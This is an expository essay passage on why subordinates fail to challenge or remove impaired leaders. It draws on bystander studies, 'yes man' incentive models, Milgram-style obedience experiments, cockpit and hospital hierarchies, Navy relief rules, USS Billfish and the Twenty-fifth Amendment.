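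An earlier experiment by Fischer shows how large that difference can be. Participants saw a man begin to attack a woman. According to the magazine The Psychologist, when the attacker was small and thin, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone posing as a participant. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help.

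The reassuring half of that result applies poorly to subtle incapacitation, which can kill everyone on board while looking like a missed radio call. The bystander effect depends on how dangerous a situation appears, so monitors who share a mild suspicion may respond more like the people who watched the small attacker.

For someone who needs help, whether anyone intervenes matters more than whether a particular bystander does. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues measured how often anyone intervened, using street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10%.

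The study defined intervening broadly. It counted calming gestures and consoling the victim, although in a check of 85 videos, consolation was the only intervention in just one. The footage had no sound, so the study missed anyone who shouted or said they were calling the police. Earlier studies based on police files found intervention in 11% to 74% of cases, which suggests that the method strongly affects the result.

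This finding doesn't refute the bystander effect, which Philpot and colleagues say they did not test. An average of 16 bystanders were present. If 16 people act independently and each has a 14% chance of intervening, there is a 91% chance that at least one will, so the victim would usually get help even if each bystander were quite reluctant.

Liebst, Philpot and colleagues studied 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen for *Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*. Somebody intervened in 85% of the incidents, but each bystander was less likely to intervene as the number present rose. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people would have others to back them up. They point out that the result need not reflect apathy, since calming a street fight may take only about three people and the rest can see that others are already helping. Knowing one of the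 people involved had a much larger effect than the number of bystanders, multiplying the odds of intervening by about twenty.

The police knew about all of these incidents, so the sample probably lacks fights that bystanders stopped early. Accident records leave out first officers who intervened and prevented an accident, for much the same reason.

A crowd's main advantage is its size, but a cockpit has only two people. If the captain fails, the first officer can't assume that someone else is dealing with it, so diffusion of responsibility should be weak. But if he is reluctant to act, nobody else is there to step in. The street studies also involve bystanders confronting strangers, who have no say in their careers, whereas a first officer's promotion may depend on the captain.

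### Why subordinates report what the boss believes

A monitor who speaks up is still no use if he only tells the principal what the principal already thinks. Prendergast (1993) explained in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* how ordinary pay and promotion can lead people to do this, even when they have no desire to flatter.

Firms often can't measure directly whether an employee's advice was good. As Prendergast (1999) notes in a review of incentives in firms, most employees work in the hope of a promotion, raise or bonus that is typically at their superiors' discretion. A superior judging advice will naturally compare it with his own view. Rewarding agreement makes some sense, because an employee who has done the research should come closer to the truth, and so to a competent boss's view, than one who has guessed. But the same reward gives the employee a reason to work out what the boss thinks and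 report that.

Suppose that an analyst's research suggests a project will take 14 months, while her boss privately expects 8. She earns more the closer her report comes to his view. What she should say depends on how much she knows about it:

- If she has no idea what he thinks, her own finding is her best guess at his, since both are estimates of the same thing. She reports 14.
- If she has picked up a hint, she reports something between 8 and 14, and moves closer to 8 the more she trusts the hint.
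- If she knows his view exactly, she reports 8.

In the last case, her report only repeats the boss's opinion and contains no information about the project. He may still take it as confirmation and become more confident.

The pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work hard, so hiring more honest people is not enough to remove it. Prendergast concluded that in some cases a firm may do best to drop incentive pay entirely and accept less effort in return for honest reports. He also expected such firms to make more decisions at the top, which makes sense if advice from below is less useful.

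Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms have to choose between hard work and truthful reporting, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both from an employee. This is an important correction to the theory, but an ordinary annual appraisal by one's boss is unlikely to be such a contract.

Advisers may slant their advice even when they want almost the same thing as the boss. In the model from *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser recommends one of several projects to a boss who can also reject them all. The adviser leans towards projects that look better, because the boss is more likely to accept them, even when both would be better off with another. Similarly, a first officer who thinks the crew should abandon the approach might instead suggest a small correction that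 the captain will probably accept.

These theories are about firms and only partly fit a cockpit. Both pilots can check their altitude objectively on an altimeter, and a first officer gains nothing from having agreed with a captain who then crashes. The theories apply better to judgement calls where the captain's opinion is the only standard. Yes-man incentives could help explain why poor tactical decisions went unchallenged more often than procedural errors in the accidents the NTSB studied, but so could honest doubt about whether a judgement was wrong.

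The analyst's example also suggests an easy remedy. She reported her own figure when she had no hint of her boss's, so a captain who wants an independent opinion should ask what the first officer would do before sharing his own plan.

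## How rank and social pressure hold people back

Contrary to the cost model, monitors do not always weigh the danger against the consequences of speaking up. The best-known evidence that people go along with an authority against their own judgement comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s.

### Milgram's experiments

Milgram told participants they were helping with a study of memory. Each was a "teacher" who tested a "learner" in the next room on pairs of words. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the experimenter told the teacher to give him an electric shock. Each shock was supposed to be 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. The teacher heard him complain, then demand to be let out, and finally go silent, which could have meant he was unconscious or dead.

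When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four prompts in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) also describes many variants, some of which resemble a monitor's situation.

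| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 26 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 0 of 20 |
| Somebody else pressed the switch while the participant did a supporting task | 37 of 40 |

When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, some participants assured him that they were raising the voltage but kept giving the weakest shock, because they disagreed with him and preferred not to say so. A first officer cannot avoid confrontation this way, because the captain sits beside him and can see what he does.

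At 150 volts, one experimenter said to stop and the other said to continue. Eighteen of the 20 participants stopped at that point, one had already stopped, and one went one step further. This is encouraging because it suggests that open disagreement between those in charge can stop almost everyone from obeying an order to continue. But the two experimenters had equal standing, unlike a captain and a first officer. The result with rebellious teachers is also of limited help to a first officer, who has no colleague of the same rank on the flight deck.

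The last variant in the table is probably the closest to a monitor's position. A first officer who lets a bad approach continue is reading checklists and working the radio while someone else flies. Participants in Milgram's variant likewise did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks, and almost all of them went along with it.

Even the participants who defied Milgram did no more than refuse to press the switch, although as far as they knew the learner might have been dying next door. Tarnow (2008), in *The Social Engineering Solution to Preventing the Murder in the Milgram Experiment*, repeats the psychologist Philip Zimbardo's observation that none of about a thousand participants called the police or went to free the learner. Milgram had expected such calls and had warned the local police.

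### Obedience or a shared goal

Much of the early criticism concerned ethics, because Milgram had deceived his participants and put many of them under severe stress. A later criticism, that some participants may not have believed the shocks were real, matters more for monitors. The psychologist Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, reported with colleagues in 2020 that participants who believed the learner was really in pain were more likely to defy the experimenter. She also found that the experimenter sometimes kept pressing participants well past the four scripted prompts.

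These objections are serious reasons not to treat 65% as the rate at which people obey harmful orders, or to apply that figure to cockpits. The differences between the variants are harder to dismiss, because disbelief would have to be much more common in some variants than in others to explain the gap between 4 of 40 and 37 of 40.

Milgram explained his results by an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes, hands over responsibility and concentrates on doing the task well. The social psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping a worthwhile scientific project. In their view, people follow an authority actively and stop when they no longer share its goals.

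The prompts provide some evidence for this. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to the science, while the fourth prompt is a plain order. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment, no participant who reached the fourth prompt continued. This weakens the idea that people simply obey orders. But those participants had already resisted three prompts, so they were the most determined in the sample, and any fourth prompt might have failed with them.

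Haslam, Reicher and Joanne Smith also asked psychologists and students to judge how strongly each of Milgram's variants would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter. Obedience was higher in the variants with higher ratings. Milgram's own theory can account for much of this pattern too, though. When two experimenters quarrel, for example, the participant has no clear project to support, but also no clear authority to obey.

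The two accounts suggest different remedies. If first officers stay silent because they have handed over responsibility, they need practice at refusing a superior. If they stay silent because they share the captain's goal, which on most flights is to land at the destination on time, they may need a reason to see abandoning an approach as part of that goal. An airline could reasonably do both.

### Can better challenging prevent a fifth of accidents?

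In *Towards the Zero Accident Goal*, Eugen Tarnow (2000) applies Milgram's findings to aviation. He compares the mistaken captain to Milgram's experimenter, the first officer to the teacher, and everyone on the aircraft to the learner. In both settings, he sees hesitant objections that the authority easily overrules and a failure to imagine any course other than the authority's. He concludes that better monitoring and challenging of captains might prevent up to 20% of all aeroplane accidents.

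The figure is a short piece of arithmetic on the accidents that the NTSB reviewed in 1994. *Strong Authority and the Milgram experiment* (2017), a web page that reproduces parts of Tarnow's text, sets it out:

1. The board carried out 75 major investigations.
2. In 19 of those accidents, a failure to monitor or challenge followed the last error that the board considered causal. Better monitoring could therefore have prevented 19/75, or about 25%.
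3. The captain was flying in 81% to 87% of the accidents, so the first officer was the one who should have challenged. Multiplying by that share gives a little over 20%.

The sum is correct, but its 75 accidents are only the ones the board investigated most closely, out of 293 in all. Counting only the 19 known cases against all 293 gives 5% to 6%, which is too low because nobody examined the other accidents for monitoring failures. The board blamed the crew at least partly in 124 of the 293. If late monitoring failures were as common in those 124 as in the 37 it studied, the answer returns to about 18%. The choice of denominator may therefore not matter much if minor accidents resemble major ones, but they may well not.

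It is harder to argue that all 19 accidents were preventable, because the board wrote that in some cases the last causal error had itself made the accident inevitable, so a challenge after it would have come too late. The board included the monitoring failure in its official statement of probable cause in only eight of the 19.

On the other hand, Tarnow counts only late failures. The board found some failure to monitor or challenge in 31 accidents, and catching an earlier error could have prevented some of the 12 of these that Tarnow leaves out. The table shows how much each choice changes the result, using Tarnow's 81% to 87% throughout.

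| Accidents counted as preventable | Out of | Share blamed on first officers' monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 31 with any monitoring failure | 75 | 33–36% |
| 19 with a late monitoring failure (Tarnow) | 75 | 21–22% |
| 8 with the failure in the probable cause | 75 | 9% |
| 19 with a late monitoring failure | 293 | 5–6% |

Every row also assumes that a challenge always works. If captains acted on half of them, the figures would halve.

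This arithmetic doesn't measure obedience, because only a first officer who noticed an error and kept quiet resembles the teachers in Milgram's experiments, and the board could not identify those cases. In Berman's cockpit observations, first officers would have caught about a fifth of the deviations they let pass if they had done as well as captains. If rank explained the same share of the failures here, it would account for about 4% of accidents. That is a rough guess based on mostly trivial lapses, but it shows how much of the 20% could come from ordinary inattention.

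Tarnow's better argument is based on which pilot was flying. Captains and first officers normally each fly about half the time, yet captains were flying in most of these accidents. Even in the 15 accidents where the board saw the least bias towards the captain flying, the captain was flying in 13, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Flights seem to be more dangerous when the junior pilot does the monitoring.

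Deference could cause the imbalance, but so could the captain's workload. In a NASA simulator experiment that the board cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying the aircraft. A captain who hands over the controls has more attention left for decisions and may make fewer bad ones for the first officer to challenge. The board declined to draw a conclusion from the imbalance.

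Tarnow's main example is a commuter aircraft that descended into trees and the ground while approaching Hibbing, Minnesota, in December 1993, killing all 18 people aboard. The captain had a reputation for intimidating colleagues, and the first officer was new. When the aircraft was too high, the first officer asked whether the captain was going to stay up there as long as he could, and the captain said yes. This was the first officer's only recorded attempt to question the approach. Tarnow believes a less obedient first officer would have saved everyone aboard.

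He may be right about the question, which was a hint when the situation needed a firm call. But in the last seconds the captain was asking about the airport lights, which pilots there switched on by clicking the microphone. The recorder picked up seven clicks, and as the aircraft first brushed the trees, the first officer was confirming that he had switched them on. The recording fits both explanations, because the first officer was carrying out the captain's instruction, as the teachers in Milgram's experiments did, and was also too busy to watch the altimeter.

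### Student pilots beside an airline captain

*Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (Fabre, 2022) tested 17 male student pilots near the end of their training, giving each the same decision with and without a captain. This comparison can separate the captain's influence from inattention.

Each student looked at pictures of the main flight display in 50 landing situations, which came in four levels of risk, and decided whether to land or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The students first decided alone. Then they met a uniformed Air France captain who flew the Airbus A380, the largest airliner in service. He shook hands, told an invented story about a difficult landing he had made in strong wind so that they would think he was willing to take risks, and left the room.

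The students went through the situations again as the captain's first officers. They made a private choice, learned what the captain wanted, and then made a final choice that he would see. The researchers had scripted the captain to land in all but the extremely risky situations.

Fabre reports in The Conversation that the students, when alone, chose to land in 57% of the moderately risky situations and 34% of the highly risky ones. With the captain, they were 19% more likely to land in the moderately risky situations and 15% more likely in the highly risky ones.

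In moderately risky situations, the students chose to land more often even before they knew what the captain wanted. Fabre thinks they were trying to look competent in front of the captain. In highly risky situations, they did so only after learning that the captain would land. Students also took longer to decide against the captain than to agree with him.

Those who saw him as more authoritarian shifted further towards his choice. How trustworthy they found him made no detectable difference, with a correlation of 0.11. But with only 17 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so this result doesn't rule out the possibility that they were sensibly trusting an expert.

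The captain also improved some decisions. In the extremely risky situations, students landed 30% of the time when deciding alone, but only 8% after learning that he wanted to go around. Deference made the students safer when the captain was right, so a remedy that removed it would lose this benefit. Fabre attributes the remaining 8%, in which students insisted on landing against the advice of an A380 captain, to beginners' overconfidence.

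The 30% figure is a reason for caution about the whole experiment. *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (Fabre, Matton and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference abstract by the same group, describes the most dangerous situations as ones in which a landing would inevitably end in an accident. Student pilots who choose to land in those situations almost a third of the time are either misreading the display or not treating the decision as they would in an aircraft.

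The solo decisions always came first, so familiarity with the pictures could also have contributed to the change. The gap in status was about as wide as commercial flying allows, and more experienced first officers would probably have yielded less. But the captain had left the room and could not argue or show displeasure, and in Milgram's experiments people obeyed an authority much less once he had left the room. A captain who is present and irritated could have a larger effect.

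### A first officer who asked to go around

Rank and social pressure can hold people back even when the danger is real, as on an Empire Airlines freight flight in January 2009. The plane, a twin-engine turboprop called an ATR 42, was approaching Lubbock, Texas, before dawn in freezing drizzle, with the first officer flying. When she called for the flaps, which let a plane fly more slowly, the left ones extended partway and the right ones did not move.

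The first officer noticed that the aircraft was not slowing as expected but said nothing. About 40 seconds after the fault began, the captain noticed a problem with the flaps. Both pilots had been trained to go around if this happened on an approach, but he began looking for the cause without telling her his plan, and she kept flying. The NTSB's accident report gives the sequence that followed. The final time in that sequence is calculated from the report's statement that the second stall warning came about 27 seconds before impact.

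| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:35:29 | At about 900 feet, the control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnects |
| 04:35:40 | The first officer asks, "should I go around?" The captain says no and tells her to keep descending |
| 04:35:44 | In a strained voice, she says they are getting close. The captain asks whether she wants him to take the controls, and she does |
| 04:36:00 | The stall warning sounds again, along with an automatic order to pull up. The captain soon reduces power |
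| 04:36:17 | The captain calls for maximum power |
| 04:36:27 | The aircraft hits the ground short of the runway |

Both pilots survived, though the captain was seriously hurt. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft remained controllable despite the ice and the faulty flaps. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the accident report also said that the captain could probably have prevented the crash by going around when the automatic warning to pull up sounded.

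The first officer had noticed the danger and already had the controls, so she only needed to add power and climb to go around. Instead, she asked for permission. She later told investigators that the question had been "her way of saying that she wanted to go around without stepping on toes".

The NTSB blamed a "steep authority gradient". The captain had 13,935 flying hours and long experience of ice, and colleagues called him a guru. His second-in-command had 2,109 hours and very little experience of ice. Given that gap, her explanation for accepting his answer sounds reasonable. She thought he had a good reason and trusted him to make the right decision. This is closer to Haslam and Reicher's willing follower than to someone obeying an order against her own judgement.

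But trust does not explain her silence in the final half-minute. She was still worried after he took the controls, felt she should have called for a go-around again, and could not say why she hadn't. The captain's expertise in icing was also a poor reason to accept this decision, because a stall warning close to the ground requires full power no matter who is flying, and she knew that as well as he did.

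Her question may also have been less clear to him than she thought. Other captains said she was willing to stand up for something in the cockpit but often asked about things she already knew how to do. A captain who had flown with her might easily hear "should I go around?" as another request for reassurance. He also told investigators that he had not heard the autopilot disconnect and was surprised to find her flying by hand, so he may not have realised how much trouble she was in. Saying "I'm going around" would have removed the ambiguity and taken no longer.

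The captains' description also suggests that she was not simply timid. Milanovich and colleagues argue that deference in cockpits comes less from domineering captains and meek first officers than from status, which also shapes who influences whom in many other groups. On this view, hiring more confident first officers would not solve the problem.

Fabre cites a 2011 study in which pilots went on to land in 95% of the unstable approaches they should have abandoned. A first officer who asks for a go-around is therefore asking the captain to do something that crews rarely do and that leads to a hazardous outcome one time in ten.

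In discussing this flight, the accident report cited a survey of 249 British airline pilots. Nearly 40% of the first officers surveyed said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience and authority. The report dates the survey to 1992 but cites a 1983 conference paper for it, so the pilots may have answered before most airlines taught crews to question one another.

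The survey is good evidence that silence was widespread, since these pilots were admitting to something unflattering. But it provides little evidence of how often first officers withhold a given concern, because one who raised 98 concerns and withheld two would be among the 40%.

### Nurses, surgeons and medical students

Hospitals have a similar hierarchy and allow better experiments, because researchers can stage a dangerous order and stop it before it reaches a patient. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses on duty and tell each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The capsules were harmless, but the label on the box listed 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses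 were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them.

This rate is even higher than Milgram's, although the authority was only a voice on the telephone. But in an experiment Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published in 1977, a doctor ordered an excessive dose of Valium, and only two of 18 nurses were ready to give it.

The nurses in the later experiment knew the drug, so they could judge for themselves that the dose was dangerous, and they could talk to colleagues, as nurses normally can. Hofling's nurses had an unfamiliar drug and nobody to ask. Nursing had also changed in the decade between the two experiments, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Still, people defer much less when they know of the danger themselves and have someone to check with. Milgram's experiment with rebellious teachers had already shown the power of a second dissenting person.

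A first officer usually knows enough to recognise a captain's mistake, but has no other colleague in the cockpit to turn to. A junior doctor in an operating theatre may have other colleagues present but not know enough to tell whether the surgeon is making a mistake, especially if the procedure is one the junior doctor has only read about.

The person in charge can also affect whether subordinates speak up. In a randomised trial published in 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged the others, then made a staged mistake. In the encouraged group, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% in the discouraged group.

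The surgeon had the same rank and skill in both groups, so the difference came from how he treated the students. This is much stronger evidence than the cockpit recordings, but it does not show how long the effect lasts. The students met the surgeon once and did not depend on him for a job. A trainee who has watched a surgeon humiliate somebody may not believe a friendly speech before the next operation. Even with encouragement, nearly a fifth of the students stayed silent.

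In 2019 Pattni and colleagues reviewed studies of challenging authority in operating theatres and identified hierarchy, organisational culture and education as the main influences on whether staff speak up. Most research on speaking up relies on interviews and questionnaires, which is a weakness because people are poor at predicting what they would do.

### What people expect of themselves

Milgram described his experiment to psychiatrists, students and other adults, who predicted that about 1% of participants or fewer would continue to the end. Hofling's team asked 12 qualified nurses what they would do if they received the telephone call used in the experiment, and ten said they would not give the drug. In a Dutch experiment of the 1980s that Tarnow describes, participants had to disturb a job applicant during a test that would decide whether he got the job. People predicted that 10% would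 do it, but 95% did.

In a study published in 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange directly compared predicted and actual behaviour. A stern experimenter asked students in Amsterdam to write a statement recommending a sensory deprivation study to their friends. He said an earlier version had made people panic and hallucinate, but told the students to write enthusiastically and leave out the bad effects. He then left them alone. They could write the statement, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box in the room.

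The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| | What 138 students predicted for themselves | What 149 students did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Reporting is the option closest to a monitor's duty, because the person who reports tries to stop the harm as well as refusing to take part in it. About two-thirds of the students expected to report, and fewer than one in ten did. The form was a few steps away and the experimenter had left the room, so fear of a confrontation is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

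The students making predictions were shown the unethical part of the request and had nothing else to attend to, while the students in the laboratory had a task to complete and an experimenter who treated it as routine. Predictions go wrong partly because people reading a written description don't have to notice the problem or judge it for themselves. For example, a pilot who reads about Lubbock knows from the first line that the aircraft is going to crash.

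People may not always overestimate their willingness to refuse. Nurses who predicted that they would refuse to give an overdose would have been mostly right in Rank and Jacobson's version of the experiment. People seem to base their predictions on values that stay the same across situations, and to overlook the details that decide what they do. An airline or hospital that wants to know whether its monitors will intervene should therefore stage a failure without warning them, and give little weight to questionnaires.

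## Formal rules for removing an impaired leader

Removing a ship's captain or transferring a president's powers is a bigger step than taking over an aircraft's controls, which a first officer can hand back within seconds if the takeover was a mistake. Authority over many people passes to someone else, often the person who called for the change. Organisations therefore have rules about who may start a removal, what they must show, who decides, and how the leader can return.

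| Leader | Who can start | What they must show | Who decides | How the leader returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy captain, relieved by a subordinate | The next officer in line | Obvious and irretrievable harm to the public interest | A superior, or the subordinate if none can be reached | No set procedure |
| US president | The vice president, with most of the cabinet | That the president is "unable" to do the job | The same officials, then Congress if the president objects | By written declaration, unless two-thirds of both houses disagree |
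| Hospital doctor | Any colleague | Grounds for concern | The hospital or licensing board | The authority clears the doctor to practise |
| Chief executive | The directors | Nothing in particular | A majority of the board | Only if the board reappoints him |

### Relieving a ship's captain

If a US Navy captain dies, is absent or is incapacitated, the executive officer takes command without asking anyone. This rule, from the Navy regulations chapter *Precedence, Authority and Command*, works well when the incapacity is obvious, but it provides no procedure for establishing incapacity when the captain insists that he is well.

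A separate article, number 1088, covers that harder case. A subordinate may relieve the captain by placing him under arrest or on the sick list, but needs approval from naval headquarters or the senior officer present unless it is clearly impracticable to ask. A subordinate who acts alone must meet five conditions to be vindicated:

- He is next in succession to command.
- He cannot refer the matter to a superior whom he and the captain share.
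- He is certain that the captain is not following instructions unknown to him.
- He has thought carefully and investigated as exhaustively as he practicably can.
- He is thoroughly convinced that a reasonable, prudent and experienced officer would consider the removal necessary.

The situation must also allow only the conclusion that leaving the captain in command will "seriously and irretrievably prejudice the public interests". Afterwards, the subordinate must report fully to his superiors.

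These conditions guard against real mistakes. A captain on a strange course may have secret orders, for example. But a subordinate can hardly be certain that there are no instructions he hasn't seen. Together, the conditions require him to be almost certain before he intervenes, so they may never allow him to act against a captain with disordered judgement who can give a plausible reason for each order.

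The article also requires the subordinate to rely on the official views of others qualified to judge, and makes everyone who advised him share the responsibility. This discourages hasty plots but also gives the ship's doctor or engineer a good reason not to give an opinion.

Superiors face a much lower bar for removing a leader than subordinates do. *USS Mason Commander Relieved* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an admiral relieved the captain of the destroyer USS Mason because of a "loss of confidence" in his ability to command, a standard phrase in Navy announcements. During the Second World War, two senior officers removed the captain of the submarine USS Seahorse and promoted his second-in-command, Slade Cutter, without waiting for further details. They had known Cutter for a decade.

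Seahorse's crew did not welcome Cutter as their new captain. The old captain had often criticised him in front of them, and some of the men thought he was a madman, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Confidence in Our Team*. Cutter became one of the most successful American submarine captains of the war. A captain has months to shape the views of others on board, so those views can be poor evidence about him.

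### USS Billfish, November 1943

On 11 November 1943, Japanese warships attacked the submarine USS Billfish in the Makassar Strait. The captain, Frederick Lucas, had never been on a war patrol before taking command. The engineering officer, Lieutenant Charles Rush, had been on several but was only fourth in seniority.

Rush began with a soft intervention. According to his interview in the Submarine Force Museum's *Captain Rush Responds, Part II*, Lucas thought an approaching destroyer was too far away to have found them. Rush told him they were dead if he didn't do something. Lucas was shocked to hear this from a junior officer but asked what to do, and Rush told him to go deep.

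The boat had reached about 200 feet when the first six depth charges exploded. The sonar operator reported that the captain was "out of it". Rush was managing the boat's depth from the control room and stayed there for about 12 hours. He had some reason to stay, since the executive officer was still giving steering orders from the conning tower, the compartment above.

When another officer finally relieved him, Rush climbed up and found nobody at the wheel. The boat had been heading generally north-east the whole time. In the Submarine Force Museum's *Captain Rush Responds, Part III*, he recalls announcing, "I have the conn", meaning that he was taking control of the boat's movements, and the executive officer nodded. Rush guessed that the boat was leaking oil and that the enemy was following the trail. He turned the boat round and took it back beneath the slick, and the attackers lost it.

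It is unclear how impaired the executive officer was. Smith, in *One Man, Six Commands at Sea, Part II*, describes both senior men as babbling. Rush remembers the executive officer as a good officer who was worn out by foul air and said he had tried everything. If Rush is right, the executive officer consented to the takeover, which made it far easier than removing someone who resists.

Rush did not formally relieve Lucas, and as fourth in seniority he would have had trouble meeting the conditions for doing so in today's regulations. He saved the boat by taking the conn, which left the decision about who should command her until later.

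That worked only while Lucas was too impaired to object. About two weeks later, Billfish found a Japanese convoy at night. Lucas approached to 10,000 yards, more than three times the useful range of his torpedoes, then turned and fled. Rush told him this was wrong. Lucas went back but fled again at the same distance. Rush asked to make the attack himself, and Lucas said he couldn't turn over command. Rush replied that he wanted only the conn. Lucas still refused, but promised to leave the submarine service when they got back (Submarine Force Museum).

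In Smith's version of the bargain, Rush demanded that Lucas ask to be relieved and threatened to report him if he did not. Lucas kept the promise in both versions.

No senior officer learned the reason. Rush did not report the breakdown because he would have been accusing Lucas of a court-martial offence, and he asked himself whether he wanted to get the man shot. The captain wrote the patrol report and left it out. Smith quotes the diary of their admiral, Ralph Christie, who was "quite well satisfied" with Lucas and would not have removed him for his two unproductive patrols.

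A year later the Navy gave Lucas another submarine, whose captain had fallen ill. He finished that patrol without making an attack, and later commanded surface ships, including a heavy cruiser, with apparent success (Smith, in *One Man, Six Commands at Sea, Part III*). Rush's silence was kind to Lucas, but it put a second crew under a captain who had already broken down. The severity of the possible punishment protected Lucas by making Rush unwilling to report him. If Lucas could have been moved easily to other duties, without disgrace, the facts might have come out sooner.

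Much of this account comes from Rush, speaking almost 60 years later about an episode in which he was the hero. But three chief petty officers from the boat signed statements supporting his Navy Cross, according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Captain Rush Responds, Part V*. The rules required a senior officer to have witnessed the action, which was a difficult condition to meet because Rush had taken over when his seniors failed. He still received the medal in 2002.

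### Woodrow Wilson's stroke

The United States had no comparable procedure for a president until 1967. The Constitution passed a president's powers to the vice president in case of "inability", but did not specify who should determine inability or whether the president could regain his powers.

In October 1919 President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke that paralysed his left side. His wife, Edith, and his doctor, Cary Grayson, concealed how ill he was, and Edith controlled which people and papers reached him. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, suggested to Wilson's private secretary that the vice president should take over, but the private secretary and Grayson both refused to help declare Wilson disabled.

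The vice president, Thomas Marshall, received no official account of Wilson's condition and did not want to look like a usurper. Lansing called cabinet meetings to keep the government running, and Wilson forced him to resign over them in February 1920. Wilson stayed in office until his term ended in March 1921, 17 months after the stroke.

Access to Wilson was limited to the people most personally loyal to him, which excluded the officials who might have acted. Marshall's caution is understandable, because if he had taken over and Wilson had then declared himself well, two men would have claimed presidential power with no agreed way to choose between them.

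Congress began to study presidential inability seriously after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. In hearings, it examined who should start a transfer of power and who should decide whether the president was unable to serve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 4*. Congress proposed the Twenty-fifth Amendment in 1965, and the states ratified it in 1967.

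### Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment

Section 3 of the amendment lets presidents hand over their own powers temporarily, as several have done before a general anaesthetic. Section 4 is for a president who cannot or will not do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The vice president and a majority of the 15 heads of executive departments (at least eight) declare in writing to the leaders of both houses of Congress that the president is unable to discharge the powers and duties of the office. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
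2. The president may declare in writing, at any time, that the inability no longer exists.
3. The vice president and a majority of the department heads have four days to dispute this. If they don't, the president resumes power.
4. If they do, Congress decides. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and then has 21 days. The vice president remains acting president in the meantime.
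5. The vice president continues only if two-thirds of those voting in each house find the president unable. If either house falls short, or the deadline passes, the president resumes power.

If every member votes, the vice president needs 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 34 senators are enough to restore the president. The dispute can last at most 27 days from the president's declaration. A president who loses the vote keeps the title and can claim to have recovered any number of times.

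Under this design, nine people can transfer power at once, but keeping it from a president who objects takes large majorities of elected politicians. A wrongful transfer that ends within a month does much less harm than one that lasts until the next election, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The procedure also removes Marshall's difficulty, because everyone knows in advance how the president can return.

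However, even if all 15 department heads thought the president unable to serve, they could not act without the vice president, and if the vice president is also incapacitated, nobody can use Section 4 (Congressional Research Service). Congress may pass a law giving the department heads' role, but not the vice president's, to another body, though the president could veto it. One proposal is for a bipartisan commission of medical experts and retired statespeople.

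The president can also dismiss department heads before they sign, as Wilson dismissed Lansing. In a 1965 report, a House committee stated that acting heads could take part in the decision, but some senators questioned this. A president who dismissed the heads first might therefore leave a cabinet whose authority to act was disputed.

### How high the bar should be

As of late 2026, nobody has invoked Section 4, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026). This doesn't show whether its requirements are too strict. There may have been no president since 1967 who was unable to serve and unwilling to step aside, or there may have been one and the officials around him did not act.

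The main argument for a high bar is that it prevents a coup. The vice president gains power if the president is found unable to serve, and opponents of any president have a motive to describe bad decisions as illness. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) notes that members of Congress and others have called for the use of Section 4 during each of the three most recent administrations. The amendment's sponsors insisted that it was not a way to remove unpopular or failed presidents. Requiring the consent of the president's own appointees, and then of two-thirds of both houses, makes it hard to pass off a political dispute as a medical one.

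A contested case under Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is in one respect harder to win than an impeachment. Both need two-thirds of the Senate, but the Section 4 case also needs two-thirds of the House, where an impeachment needs only a simple majority. The higher threshold is defensible because Section 4 doesn't require proof of misconduct.

The argument against is that the officials who must act are the least likely to, because most are the president's political allies and owe him or her their jobs. They would very probably act if the president were in a coma, but in a gradual decline there is no obvious day to start, and each can wait for the others. The process may also be too slow for urgent cases. Birch Bayh, the senator who drafted the amendment, gave the example of a president who is unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles are on their way. Even if all were willing, nine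 officials might struggle to agree and sign a declaration in that time.

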